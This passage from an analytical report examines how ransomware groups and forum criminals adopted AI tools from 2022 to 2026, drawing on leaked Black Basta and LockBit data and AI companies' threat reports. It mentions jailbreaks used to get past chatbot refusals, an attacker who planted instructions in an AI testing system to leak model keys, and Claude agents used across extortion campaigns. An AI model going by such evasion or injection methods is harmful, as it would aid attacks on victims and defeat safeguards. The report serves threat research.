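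Hughes and colleagues argue that the effect is weak because coding never held most cybercriminals back. Pre-made tools are plentiful, and success depends more on administration and business sense. This is probably right for the people on these forums, but it applies less well to a group like Conti, which was always short of coders. Help for people who can already code would be more useful to such a group than to a beginner with a downloaded script.

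### Did the safeguards work?

In the CrimeBB threads, members had early success with jailbreaks but grew frustrated after late 2024. They complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to uncensored models on their own machines, though these were slower and needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of the AI industry, call this "compelling evidence" that safeguards make large-scale criminal use harder for beginners.

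Forum members most valued help with ordinary code, which no safeguard is meant to refuse. The evidence therefore supports only the narrow claim that safeguards mostly restrain people who need to ask for the whole crime at once. They hinder someone who can break the work into innocent-looking pieces much less, and the researchers themselves say that safeguards will not deter a motivated attacker.

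Dark AI services did not solve the problem for beginners either. Sellers advertised new ones until late 2024, but discussion of them fell from early that year. Most posts were requests for free access, speculation, or complaints that the tools did not write usable code. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products named in 50 threads in 2025, but 21 of the products came up only once or twice. WormGPT had the most mentions, 13, although it had closed nearly two years before. Over the same months, 61 threads mentioned mainstream tools, including 32 that mentioned ChatGPT.

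Fear of being watched was another obstacle. Experienced members assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were helping the police. They also suspected that dark AI services were police traps or that the sellers were stealing from their customers. Distrust had also been a problem for Conti, and AI tools that record every question seem to have made it worse.

Cost was hardly an obstacle. In June 2025 a seller on Exploit offered accounts with a $250-a-month Google AI subscription for $80 each. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which covers events up to April 2026, describes brokers who resell access to several companies' models. By then fraudsters were exploiting the demand too, and the extended CrimeBB study records a rise in fake offers of cheap Claude access.

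### Three Sophos reviews and a turning point in 2026

The security firm Sophos has reviewed criminal forums three times since ChatGPT came out, so readers can roughly compare its findings over time. The second review, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, came a year after the first.

| Review | Amount of AI talk | Dark AI services | Uses that Sophos noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
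| November 2023 | Under 100 posts on two of the four forums, against almost 1,000 on cryptocurrency | Ten | Routine coding, experiments |
| A year later | Under 150 posts in a year on one Russian-language forum, against over 1,000 on cryptocurrency | Three new ones | Spam, mass mailing, searching through data |
| To April 2026 | No count | Several tools sold as "AI-enabled" | Voice bots, resold access, hired specialists |

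In 2023, members of the less skilled forums experimented more, while members of Exploit and XSS mostly discussed future possibilities. But the administrator of XSS set up a chatbot for members, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When a user asked it for a password-guessing tool, it refused and recommended learning about ethical hacking.

A year later little had changed. One of the three new dark AI services had a broken link, and a user dismissed another as no different from ordinary ChatGPT. The main change was that a handful of spamming and mailing tools now had a model built in. Criminals' first routine use of AI was therefore in the most mundane part of their business, about two years after ChatGPT's release.

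The 2026 review describes more established sellers. On 25 March a forum member with over 400 posts and a good reputation announced Leak Bazaar, a marketplace advertised as using machine learning to sort stolen company data so that buyers can pay for only the part they want. On 9 April a seller known for tools that disable endpoint detection software advertised a version of Cobalt Strike, the intrusion program Conti used, connected to Claude. Sophos did not test any of these products and thinks that some sellers use AI as a marketing label. The third review describes new kinds of offers, but it left out the post counts and was done by a different research team, so it can't be used to measure how much discussion of AI grew.

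The sample in the extended CrimeBB study had reached 175,290 threads by 10 July 2026. It grew roughly four times as fast per month in the last seven months, when it gained 77,395 threads, as in the 37 months before, when it gained 97,895. Hughes and colleagues do not discuss the increase, and part of it could come from changes in what the archive collected.

They identify January 2026 as a turning point, when forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as ordinary software companies. Members mostly wanted it for the general programming involved in running an illegal business, and beginners still complained that they could not get useful results.

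AI coding became the normal way to work but didn't make people noticeably richer. Members typically announced a finished AI-built project, then complained that nobody would buy it. Some who lived partly on fraud talked about taking low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income. Members discussed AI agents mainly for administration, maintenance and running bots.

Forum members took just over three years after ChatGPT's release to start using AI routinely for coding. But the coding tools they adopted in 2026 were much better than anything available in 2022, and the delay was a few months at most if measured from the updated Claude models that ordinary companies were adopting that winter. The shorter delay is more relevant to how criminals will respond to the next good tool, provided that it is as easy to get and as general in purpose.

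### The market for AI specialists

Criminals who cannot use a tool well can hire someone who can. This trade was small in the first half of 2025, when offers of custom AI development made up 4% of the themes that Dupont and colleagues recorded. When one programmer claimed five years of AI experience, someone quickly replied that he might recruit him for his team. In May 2025 another member offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up models that would answer illegal questions. Full-time, that would be about $19,000 a month, roughly twice the top wage that Conti's Mango said good coders earned in 2021. But it was one offer for a short job, and there is no sign that anyone earned that much month after month.

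Sophos reports that since 1 January 2026, several people known for recruiting coders, blockchain developers and social engineers have advertised for prompt engineers, who specialise in writing instructions for AI models. It doesn't give the number of adverts or the wages offered. Hughes and colleagues also found that AI "skills" were in heavy demand on the forums in 2026, though the word can also mean the instruction files that some AI agents load.

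An advertisement from an established recruiter is better evidence of intent than a beginner's enthusiasm, because recruiters risk their time and reputation. It suggests that at least some criminal businesses are buying or building tools. It also fits the finding that AI mostly helps people who know what they are doing, since businesses would have little reason to hire a specialist if the models did everything on request.

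### Could the forums be missing the important part?

Hughes and colleagues found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026. Daniel Thomas, one of the three researchers, told the University of Strathclyde that experimentation was "not yet translating into widespread, step-change capability". They advised industry not to panic yet.

Nearly a third of the threads Dupont and colleagues studied were highly technical, yet the overall picture was still one of "experimental curiosity". This partly answers the objection that forums are full of beginners and people with something to sell. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that some of the posters may have been undercover security analysts. Sophos sells protection against attackers, so any commercial bias would probably lead it to exaggerate the threat, and its two early reports of indifference deserve some extra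 weight.

The objection that skilled groups talk in private is harder to answer. Hughes and colleagues accept that they cannot see invitation-only forums or closed groups, and Dupont and colleagues note that criminals have good reason to keep valuable methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would leave traces, because somebody would sell tools or write guides, and anyone who could prove a repeatable method would gain status and customers. They looked for such a market and did not find one.

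This argument works well for products that only criminals would want, but it is weaker for mainstream AI tools, as one of their own findings shows. When members asked for bots that could browse marketplaces like a human, others usually told them to use legitimate companies' agents, so no criminal market for such bots was needed and none developed. A ransomware affiliate with an ordinary subscription to a coding assistant would leave just as little trace. The leaked chat of The Gentlemen shows members of one organised group discussing AI models among themselves.

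People may also stop discussing a method because it works. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined steadily, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods had started to work and people no longer needed advice. Discussion of dark AI services also declined, but in that case people wrote that they were disappointed. There were too few posts about ransomware to distinguish success from disappointment, so anyone who cites the forums in a forecast of what AI will do for ransomware groups is relying mostly on a lack of posts.

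The last objection is that the studies may have ended too early. Lin and colleagues' data end in 2023 and those of Dupont and colleagues in July 2025, both before the coding tools that changed forum habits. The CrimeBB extension covers the first half of 2026, but it rests on a close reading of 575 threads, compared with 3,203 for the earlier period. Hughes and colleagues expect new criminal markets to appear if ordinary companies manage to automate whole jobs with agents. The exposed servers that researchers found in October 2026, three months after the CrimeBB data end, belonged to ransomware affiliates who were already directing agents inside victims' networks.

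## Black Basta and LockBit, 2023–2025: the first leaks from the chatbot years

Black Basta appeared in April 2022, while Conti was shutting down, and several of its members came from Conti. According to Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks*, another former Conti member recognised its leader, who used the name GG, as Tramp, the manager who had asked how he could trust newcomers with so much money involved. *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal the gang's operations* (Paganini, 2025) cites an estimate by Elliptic and Corvus Insurance that the group had collected at least $107 million from more than 90 victims by late 2023.

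The leaked chats begin almost ten months after ChatGPT's release, so they are the first whose writers could have used a chatbot throughout. They also help answer the objection that forum studies miss what skilled groups say in private. In *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak*, analysts at Flare, whose search tool Dupont and colleagues used for their forum study, concluded that a substantial part of criminal activity happens outside forums.

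### The leak and its size

On 11 February 2025 a Telegram user called ExploitWhispers posted Black Basta's messages, which cover about a year from September 2023. Few people noticed until 20 February, according to SecurityWeek. The leaker claimed to be punishing the group for attacking Russian banks, which Russian-speaking criminals usually leave alone.

Trellix found no evidence of such attacks in the chats, and analysts at the security firm Intel 471 told Communications of the ACM that they couldn't substantiate them. However, Trustwave's *Inside Black Basta* says the group expanded into financial institutions in the region. Members also went ahead with an attack on a South Korean car-parts company even though many of the compromised machines allegedly belonged to its Russian office. The leaker may therefore have had a real grievance and exaggerated it. SpyCloud's Keegan Keplinger thinks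 the leaker was already inside the chat, perhaps as a member of a partner team.

The messages look genuine. *Inside BRUTED* (Büyükkaya, 2025) describes how analysts at the security firm EclecticIQ checked servers named in the chats and found the group's software on them.

Reports of the leak's size vary. SpyCloud's *Exposed Credentials & Ransomware Operations* gives 180,000 messages, Trustwave more than 190,000, eSentire nearly 200,000 and Trellix over 200,000. Cardiet (2026), in *From Conti to The Gentlemen*, gives the most exact figure, 196,045 messages in a 47-megabyte file. The other figures are close enough to be rounded counts of the same file.

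Hudson Rock, a security firm that built a chatbot for searching the leak, advertised it as containing a million messages. That can't be right, because a file of this size would then have only 47 characters per message, including the date, sender and chat room. Hudson Rock may have counted lines, since a file that puts each part of a message on its own line would have about five lines per message, or roughly a million in all.

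### What members did with ChatGPT

The published analyses describe four uses of ChatGPT, an attempt to find a dark AI service, and the sharing of paid accounts. Abnormal AI's *Exploring Black Basta’s Use of Generative AI to Supercharge Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces the messages and gives dates for all but one episode.

| Date | Who | Purpose | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2023 | NN and GG | To find WormGPT, a dark AI service | No analyst reports that they got it |
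| 21 February 2024 | NN, who broke into networks | To calm an employee who had noticed him | The employee thanked him |
| 4–8 April 2024 | GG | To share paid ChatGPT accounts | The main coder declined one |
| 9 April 2024 | Mecor, a malware developer | To find out why a program wouldn't start | Fixed, according to Trellix |
| 27 May 2024 | Tinker, a negotiator | To collect contact details for a company's staff | Analysts disagree on whether he was already doing it |
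| Undated | GG, instructing the main coder | To rewrite tools that security software had detected | No published result |

In October, NN posted a Russian article about WormGPT. GG reposted it within half a minute and told the others to find out where to get the service. But WormGPT's developer had closed it in August, and other sellers were now reusing the name.

In February NN connected to an employee's computer and accidentally took over the screen the employee was using. The employee panicked and opened a chat window. NN had ChatGPT write a believable letter about a professional network check and sent it. About 18 minutes after first telling his colleagues about the problem, he reported that the employee had thanked him for explaining. This is the clearest success in the chats. The letter saved the intrusion, and ChatGPT only had to produce fluent, official-sounding English quickly.

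Abnormal AI says the ChatGPT accounts were stolen. Trellix says GG bought them on an online marketplace, which fits better with the sales listing he posted on 8 April. Both could be true if the seller had stolen them. Half a minute after GG posted the listing, YY, who wrote Black Basta's encryption software, replied that he didn't need an account yet because he had nothing to ask.

GG complained that security firm Rapid7's software was detecting all the group's tools, and he talked of dismissing all but two people. He wanted everything rewritten in another programming language, suggested using ChatGPT, and had a way around it if ChatGPT refused. YY wasn't sure what GG was asking him to do, and later checked which language GG meant. Every line in Abnormal AI's transcript carries GG's name, but the text reads like a conversation, so he was probably pasting in messages from elsewhere.

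Analysts disagree about whether Tinker had already used GPT to automate his search for contacts. When GG asked him to gather contacts for a company, for spam and phone calls, Tinker replied that he mainly used LinkedIn and old spam databases, and that the new GPT automated all of this through its open interface for programmers. Trellix and Abnormal AI take this to mean that he had already automated the work, but eSentire thinks he planned to do it at some point. The original message is ambiguous and contains a typing error that Abnormal AI translates as "the new PNG".

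eSentire also mentions smaller traces without dates. NN asked for advice on scripts and was frustrated about getting access to ChatGPT. Ugway, who ran spam campaigns, shared material on using ChatGPT for fraudulent emails and remarked on another occasion that it had gone crazy.

### Was the group "operationalizing" AI?

Abnormal AI concludes that Black Basta was "operationalizing" generative AI, not just experimenting with it. Cardiet says ChatGPT was "in daily use" by 2024, but she lists the same four examples: the letter, the faulty program, the rewriting and the contact details. The group sent about 520 messages a day for more than a year, and none of these analysts says how many mentioned AI.

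By comparison, eSentire counted 380 different links to ZoomInfo, the business database that Conti had adopted in 2021. That's about one new link a day, as you'd expect from a tool in routine use.

The comparison is slightly biased against ChatGPT, because members had to share a ZoomInfo link to discuss a victim, while someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph of English has no reason to tell colleagues. On 9 April, Mecor wrote that he would try asking ChatGPT, and GG told him to go ahead. Neither treated it as unusual, so Mecor may have been using it regularly without mentioning it.

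The chats are therefore better evidence of AI use by individuals than by the group as a whole. Several members had tried ChatGPT, the leader was acquiring accounts, and at least one developer probably used it habitually. But the chats don't show that the group had reorganised any of its work around AI, and its main coder, who had the most obvious use for it, turned down an account. eSentire describes adoption as "varied" and says it depended on access, knowledge and what else was available, which fits the messages better than Abnormal AI's conclusion does. Abnormal AI sells protection against AI-written emails, so it has a commercial interest in the stronger claim.

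Cardiet found no case of AI inventing new malware in the four leaks she read. The closest example in Black Basta's chats is GG's order to translate existing tools from one programming language to another.

### Sixty-two software flaws

Members talked about software flaws much more often and more precisely. The security firm VulnCheck published Garrity's analysis, *Exposing CVEs from Black Bastas’ Chats*, on 24 February 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Leaked ransomware chat logs offer unique insights into attack methodologies* (2025). Garrity collected every CVE (the catalogue number of a publicly known flaw) in the chats and compared its publication date with the date of its first mention.

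Garrity found 62 flaws mentioned in the chats. Of these, 53 were already known to have been exploited, not necessarily by this group, and 44 were in the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Members discussed flaws in 11 products, including firewalls and Microsoft's Outlook, within days of the security advisories. Garrity doesn't give an average delay.

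An average would be hard to interpret anyway, because 23 of the 62 flaws have catalogue numbers from 2022 or earlier. Those flaws were already old when the leaked chats began, and many came up because someone had shared a list of the most exploited flaws of 2022. So the finding about speed can rest on at most 39 flaws, only 17 of which have numbers from 2024.

Members mentioned three flaws before the official catalogue listed them. Mishcon de Reya took this as a sign that the group had contacts among the people who discover flaws. Garrity's simpler explanation is that the vendors had already announced the flaws in their own advisories and the catalogue was slow to add them. The group had probably read those advisories.

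As Garrity points out, a mention of a flaw doesn't prove that anyone used it in an attack. The same caution applies to the web addresses in the chats. Cloudflare's *Black Basta’s blunder* (2025) checked the addresses that members had set up against the company's traffic data and found that many had never been used. But members clearly did more than discuss some flaws. One message reports that a new Outlook exploit had been tested on a real network and worked well.

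The strongest case is a Windows flaw that gives an attacker fuller control of a machine, which Microsoft patched in March 2024. That June, the security firm Symantec described Black Basta's use of the flaw and found versions of the exploit dating back to December 2023. eSentire found signs in the chats that the group had been using versions since November 2023. If so, the group had the exploit about four months before the patch, and its adoption lag for this flaw, measured from publication, was negative.

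The group mostly used free code that researchers had published rather than paying for secret exploits, and colleagues told members off for buying repackaged versions of the free code. GG passed on a seller's listings, including a $200,000 exploit for a remote-access product, but eSentire couldn't tell whether the group bought it. Garrity describes the group's interest in buying as hesitant. Trustwave says the group did acquire exploits for flaws that the products' makers didn't yet know about, though its summary doesn't identify a purchase.

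### The password-guessing system

Black Basta's most important automation did not use AI. Büyükkaya describes a password-guessing system that members had used since 2023, which analysts at EclecticIQ named BRUTED after a label in its result files. It searched the internet for companies' remote login pages for staff and tried large numbers of names and passwords on them, combining leaked passwords with its own guesses. It ran many attempts in parallel, hid where they came from and reported any that worked to a central server. It could target login products from seven vendors.

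This is ordinary programming. Comments in the code referred to an older server, which suggests that the group had replaced at least one earlier version and maintained the system as well as built it. The main servers went down because nobody had paid the bill, a problem Conti had also had, and GG had to renew them for three months.

SpyCloud used an AI model to summarise the chats day by day and traced how the system grew in importance. Password guessing had always been one of several ways in, along with botnets (networks of infected machines), which were fading by the end of 2023. Some of the people who ran the botnets did not return after the Russian January holidays, and password guessing began to take over. By July 2024 most of the team had gone, and the remaining leaders were buying 1,000 servers for password guessing. Lapa, who looked after the system, had suggested the purchase, and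 GG eventually paid.

With few people left, the leaders spent their money that summer on more servers for a method they already had, a sign of what they valued. They had paid ChatGPT accounts by then, and Tinker had told GG in May that the new model could automate the search for targets.

### What the group bought, rented and built

eSentire found that purchases went through GG, who tested samples before approving a deal. Most prices in the chats are in dollars, though members didn't always name a currency.

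| Product or service | Price | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| A year's exclusive use of a loader | $1 million | Rented it for several months instead |
| Hidden remote-control program, from the same seller | 15,000 | Bought, according to Ugway |
| A second loader | $4,000 a month | Rented |
| A private loader | $84,000 a month | Received an offer; no reported outcome |
| A loader disguised as trusted software | About $5,000 a month | Debated renting it or making their own |
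| Certificates that make Windows trust a program | $4,000–5,000 each | Bought three |
| Password collector | $1,199 for life | GG approved it at once |
| Exploit for a remote-access product | $200,000 | Shared the listing; outcome unclear |
| Phone callers | 50 cents a call | Hired at least two |

Paganini quotes the research collective vx-underground for the $84,000 offer, and most of the other figures come from Trellix and eSentire. Trellix also saw a 0.75 bitcoin payment to the seller of the first loader, who offered four more months for 2.5 bitcoin. He had 28 subscribers and wanted to work for only one customer, which explains his price for exclusive use.

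The group could make small purchases very fast. In November 2023 a member told GG that he had found a new password collector on a forum, and GG told him in the same conversation to get the payment details. When the group was unhappy with a list of stolen logins, it discussed building its own database, then decided to buy a new list for several thousand dollars.

The group took much longer to build its own tools. YY had spent two years on a program for controlling machines inside a victim's network. GG wanted to use it in place of Cobalt Strike, the commercial intrusion program that Conti also used. In April 2024 GG said that the group had needed a year to develop its own loader, Pikabot, after police took down Qakbot, the malware it had relied on. The takedown was in August 2023, less than eight months earlier, so either he was exaggerating or the work had started before then.

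In May 2024 an attack on Ascension, an American hospital network, brought unwelcome attention. Without telling YY, GG asked Mecor to write new ransomware based on Conti's leaked source code. GG offered him 5% of each ransom and $100,000 from the first. GG thought Mecor could do it in a month. Mecor planned to have a basic version in June and the first attacks in September. The chats end on 28 September, and none of these analysts reports an attack using the new ransomware.

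Black Basta also wanted the security products that its victims used. Conti had bought one such product through a French company for about €14,800 plus fees. GG had a cheaper plan, which was to use stolen identities to get trial licences from five security companies. Like Conti, the group sometimes used a middleman. Flare found that Black Basta rented most of its servers from legitimate hosting companies through resellers that took cryptocurrency. A seller's refusal therefore hindered the group less than it had hindered Conti, at least for servers.

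### Phone calls through Microsoft Teams

The group adopted one new method of deception faster than it adopted ChatGPT. In autumn 2023 members began looking into sending malware to employees through Microsoft Teams, which many companies use for chat and calls, and they were soon doing it with publicly available tools. In spring 2024 an outside adviser named Nickolas suggested calling people on Teams while posing as their company's IT department. GG said he had sent messages that way a year earlier but had never called anyone.

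The group also flooded employees with spam and then phoned to offer help. It hired outside callers, gave them a script and a list of names in a shared spreadsheet, and had a manager direct them call by call. eSentire thinks some calls were made only to check which numbers worked. In May 2024 GG shared a Rapid7 report on the group's campaign and regretted that researchers had already identified it.

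Within months, Black Basta had tried the idea, paid human callers to carry it out and attracted a published analysis. At 50 cents a call, an AI voice would have saved little money. The method also outlasted the group, since The Gentlemen later drew on its playbook, according to KELA.

### Why flaws moved faster than AI

The lag to first mention of a flaw was days, while the first documented use of ChatGPT came almost 15 months after its release. These lags are not directly comparable, because mention and use are different stages of adoption and members may have used ChatGPT before the period the leak covers.

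The group took weeks longer to first mention WormGPT, a dark AI service, than to first mention the flaws. Customers were paying for WormGPT by 20 July 2023, and it first appears in the chats 11 weeks later, on 6 October. The group may have mentioned it before the leaked chats begin, but GG's reaction suggests that he had just heard of it. Another AI tool may have come up sooner after its release. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and if Tinker meant that model when he referred to "the new GPT", he mentioned it within two weeks.

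The larger difference came after the first mention, and the chats suggest several reasons for it. A new flaw has an obvious use, which is breaking into a particular product. There is often free code for it, and the group already had people whose work was breaking into networks. ChatGPT could help with many things, but someone had to work out what to do with it. The clearest evidence of this in the chats is YY's reply that he had nothing to ask.

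Flaws also lose value as companies install patches, so a member who waits a month has fewer victims to attack. Members lost nothing by putting off trying a chatbot for that long. No one in the chats makes this argument, but it fits the habit of discussing flaws within days.

Access was a smaller obstacle. NN had trouble getting access to ChatGPT, and GG had to buy accounts and hand them out, whereas researchers' exploit code was free to download. But the group could pay for what it wanted, so this probably delayed its use of AI by weeks at most.

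Urgency seems to have mattered for every tool. Three of the four documented uses of ChatGPT began when something had gone wrong: an employee had noticed the intruder, a program wouldn't start, or security software was catching everything. The fourth was in response to a request from GG, who wanted the contacts the same day. Password guessing also expanded when the botnets and the people who ran them were gone. Members tended to pick up a tool when their usual method failed, and had little reason to change methods while the usual one worked.

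The password system shows the advantage of an existing tool. Lapa's suggestion needed a payment from GG but no new skill. To get as much from ChatGPT in 2024, the group would have had to redesign how it found and approached victims, and most of the people who could have done that left over the summer. According to Trellix, GG sent no messages from 20 June to 3 July, around the time of his arrest abroad. He approved every purchase, so the group could adopt little while he was away.

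The chats don't show how useful the AI of 2024 would have been to a group that tried harder. Their only evidence of how much AI helped is that NN got his letter faster than he could have written it. They end before coding tools became good enough to change forum members' habits in 2026.

### What LockBit charged its affiliates

LockBit was for years one of the biggest ransomware-as-a-service brands. Britain's National Crime Agency led an operation against it in 2024, and the database leaked in May 2025 covers the relaunch that followed. Cardiet counts 75 affiliates and 103 victims in the database, while Cisco Talos found negotiations with 208 victims, so the two evidently counted different things.

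The database comes from the website where affiliates prepared their attacks, and *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes its 14 tables. One holds invitations to an entry-level programme that LockBit used to scout for new affiliates. Joining cost $777, less than Black Basta paid for a password collector. If all 75 affiliates had paid the fee, the total would have been about $58,000, very little compared with one large ransom, so the fee probably served to keep out time-wasters.

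Affiliates could create copies of the encryption software for each victim and choose which functions to switch on. The database recorded each copy with the victim's details and status, and held the encryption keys and negotiation chats. The administrators kept a separate list of Bitcoin addresses for collecting their own payments.

For $777, then, a newcomer could start with working ransomware without doing the testing that kept Conti's staff busy or spending two years on development, as YY did on his control program. Ransomware-as-a-service shortens the adoption lag for tools in general because the core team does the development once and every affiliate can use whatever it adds to the site. This access doesn't ensure that affiliates use the tools well. *Inside LockBit* reports that the site stored affiliates' passwords unencrypted and that some were as weak as "Lockbit123".

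## What AI companies and security firms report from their own systems, 2025–2026

Data from AI companies and security firms covers the first seven months of 2025, for which no group's internal chats have leaked, and continues into 2026. It comes from accounts that AI companies ban, malware that security firms collect, and break-ins that response teams investigate. Each company sees only part of an attack and decides which cases to publish.

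### Accounts, malware samples and break-ins

AI companies learn about attackers mainly from the accounts they ban. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses automated safeguards and human investigators to find people using Claude for attacks, then closes their accounts. For the study, the team summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. They kept only the 832 accounts from March 2025 to March 2026 that had enough detail to classify, so the sample probably leaves out many people whom Anthropic stopped early.

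Anthropic can't see models that people run privately, and it may see only a fragment of an operation that also uses other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) noted that more and more of the attackers the company caught seemed to be using several models at once. Stolen API keys make attackers even harder to detect. An API key is a password that lets a program use a model at the owner's expense, so an attacker with someone else's key looks like a paying customer.

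Security firms also collect malicious programs, but a finished program rarely shows how its author wrote it and may never have been used in an attack. The security firm ESET thought it had found the first AI-powered ransomware in the wild, which it named PromptLock. It was a prototype by university researchers, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. The prototype ran one of OpenAI's downloadable models on the local machine, so OpenAI would receive no requests to inspect if a criminal copied the design.

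Incident response teams reconstruct a break-in from the victim's logs and the files attackers leave behind. This evidence doesn't include the attackers' conversations with a chatbot. An investigator who found the letter that Black Basta's NN sent to a worried employee would have had no way to tell that ChatGPT had written it. Response teams also mainly see organisations that noticed an attack and called for help.

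### Anthropic's cases

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and extort its owners. The attacker hit at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

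Claude scanned for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and helped the attacker move through networks. It then analysed the stolen files to work out a ransom for each victim and wrote the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, according to CyberInsider's *Claude AI abused for writing ransomware and running extortion campaigns*. These demands don't show what the campaign earned. Anthropic had released Claude Code as a preview that February, so this attacker took at most six months after its release to use it across a whole attack.

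Anthropic also found someone selling ransomware-as-a-service with software that Claude had written. In an earlier group, a specialist such as YY, Black Basta's main coder, would have written it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes state-backed spying, several criminal operations and one operation by a political activist.

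The largest case involved people whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. Most of their break-ins started with stolen passwords or keys. One French-speaking member used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for credentials that developers had left inside. After the attackers broke into one software provider, they stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, they used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

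The French speaker was also careless, exposing the address of one of their own servers and the access codes for several Telegram bots. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the attackers had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and reached systems holding tens of millions of an airline's passenger records.

In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal moved from attacking hotel booking and payment companies to attacking AI companies. The attacker stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, then planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, causing it to reveal its keys to several companies' models. From the same servers, the attacker then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, adapting one successful method to each. The stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model,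 but the attacker tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed.

Among these cases, Anthropic gives both the number of targets and the number of successes only for the activist. This French speaker, working alone, attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks in Europe in spring 2026 and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Agents did the reconnaissance and reviewed code, and Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software. The campaign lasted a month and used stolen API keys.

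A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins. Hughes and colleagues saw such offers multiply on criminal forums in the same months.

### How much the models did

In all these cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. The attacks relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Anthropic also observes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. More autonomy let attackers handle more victims at lower cost, but it didn't determine how much harm each victim suffered.

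Anthropic says that such campaigns would have needed teams of skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible for the lone activist but less convincing for ShinyHunters, which had already carried out large thefts. Nobody ran the same campaigns without a model, so how much the model helped is a matter of judgement. Anthropic also warns that it picked the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse.

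Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Criminals may therefore get access to the most capable commercial models later than ordinary customers do, at least while the safeguards work.

### What OpenAI and Google found

The criminal cases OpenAI reports are mostly fraud. Its June 2025 report covered ten operations, including a probable task scam from Cambodia, in which fraudsters offer people simple online work and then take money from them. By October the company had also found a criminal scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that was using ChatGPT to work faster and make fewer errors. Such groups were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new operations around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026)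 describes romance scams and a fraud involving fake lawyers, and repeats that attackers usually combine AI with older tools.

Anthropic's cases involve far more hacking than OpenAI's. This may be because hackers prefer Claude Code, which 80% of the accounts studied by Guru and colleagues had misused. The difference may also reflect which cases each company chose to publish.

Google Threat Intelligence Group can compare misuse of Google's Gemini models with the break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In November 2025, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware in active operations that consults an AI model while running and changes its behaviour accordingly. The February edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reported that attackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

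Later in 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group identified for the first time an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI's help. A zero-day exploit targets a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. The attacker was a criminal who planned to use it against many targets at once, and Google says its early discovery may have prevented the attack. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account on the forums of a model finding a new vulnerability. The exploit shows that a criminal can already have a capability that doesn't appear in forum posts, though one case doesn't show that such work has become routine.

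### What the 832 banned accounts were doing

Most of the 832 accounts asked for help before an attack. Guru and colleagues found that 69% used Claude to build tools, usually malware, and that 6.5% used it to move through a network they had broken into. The median account asked about 16 different techniques.

The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests to build tools fell by 12%, while requests to list the accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9%. This suggests that more people were using the model inside victims' networks.

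Anthropic itself designed the score, which measures how worrying an account is, not whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the American telecoms company, analysed 793 accounts that Anthropic had banned over almost the same period and reports that under 1% were high or critical risk. The rise was therefore almost entirely a shift from low to medium risk.

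Verizon then compared the entry techniques for which the 793 attackers sought AI help with how real break-ins began. Phishing made up 44% of those techniques but 16% of breaches, the same share of breaches as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI is not making phishing of organisations more successful, though it may be helping fraud against individuals, which the study doesn't cover. However, the number of phishing breaches may still have grown if the total number of breaches did. Verizon counted more breaches than the year before, but partly because it added contributors and collected more public data, so its count doesn't show whether breaches became more common.

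Exploiting software flaws accounted for 32% of the AI-assisted entry techniques, and its share of breaches rose from 20% to 31%. AI may be contributing to the rise, but the trend began before these accounts existed. Verizon has reported flaws rising towards first place since its 2024 edition.

Verizon also found that the median technique in the requests already appeared in 55 known malicious programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare, meaning that at most one known program used them. The attackers were mostly getting help with things that criminals already knew how to do. People willing to use a monitored service opened these accounts, so more careful attackers may behave differently.

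### How fast attacks moved in 2025

The annual reports from response firms cover far more cases but show less about AI. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant carried out in 2025. Verizon counted more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using its own cases, public disclosures and data from almost a hundred contributors, including response firms, police and insurers. IBM (2026) publishes a yearly study of what breaches cost.

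| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
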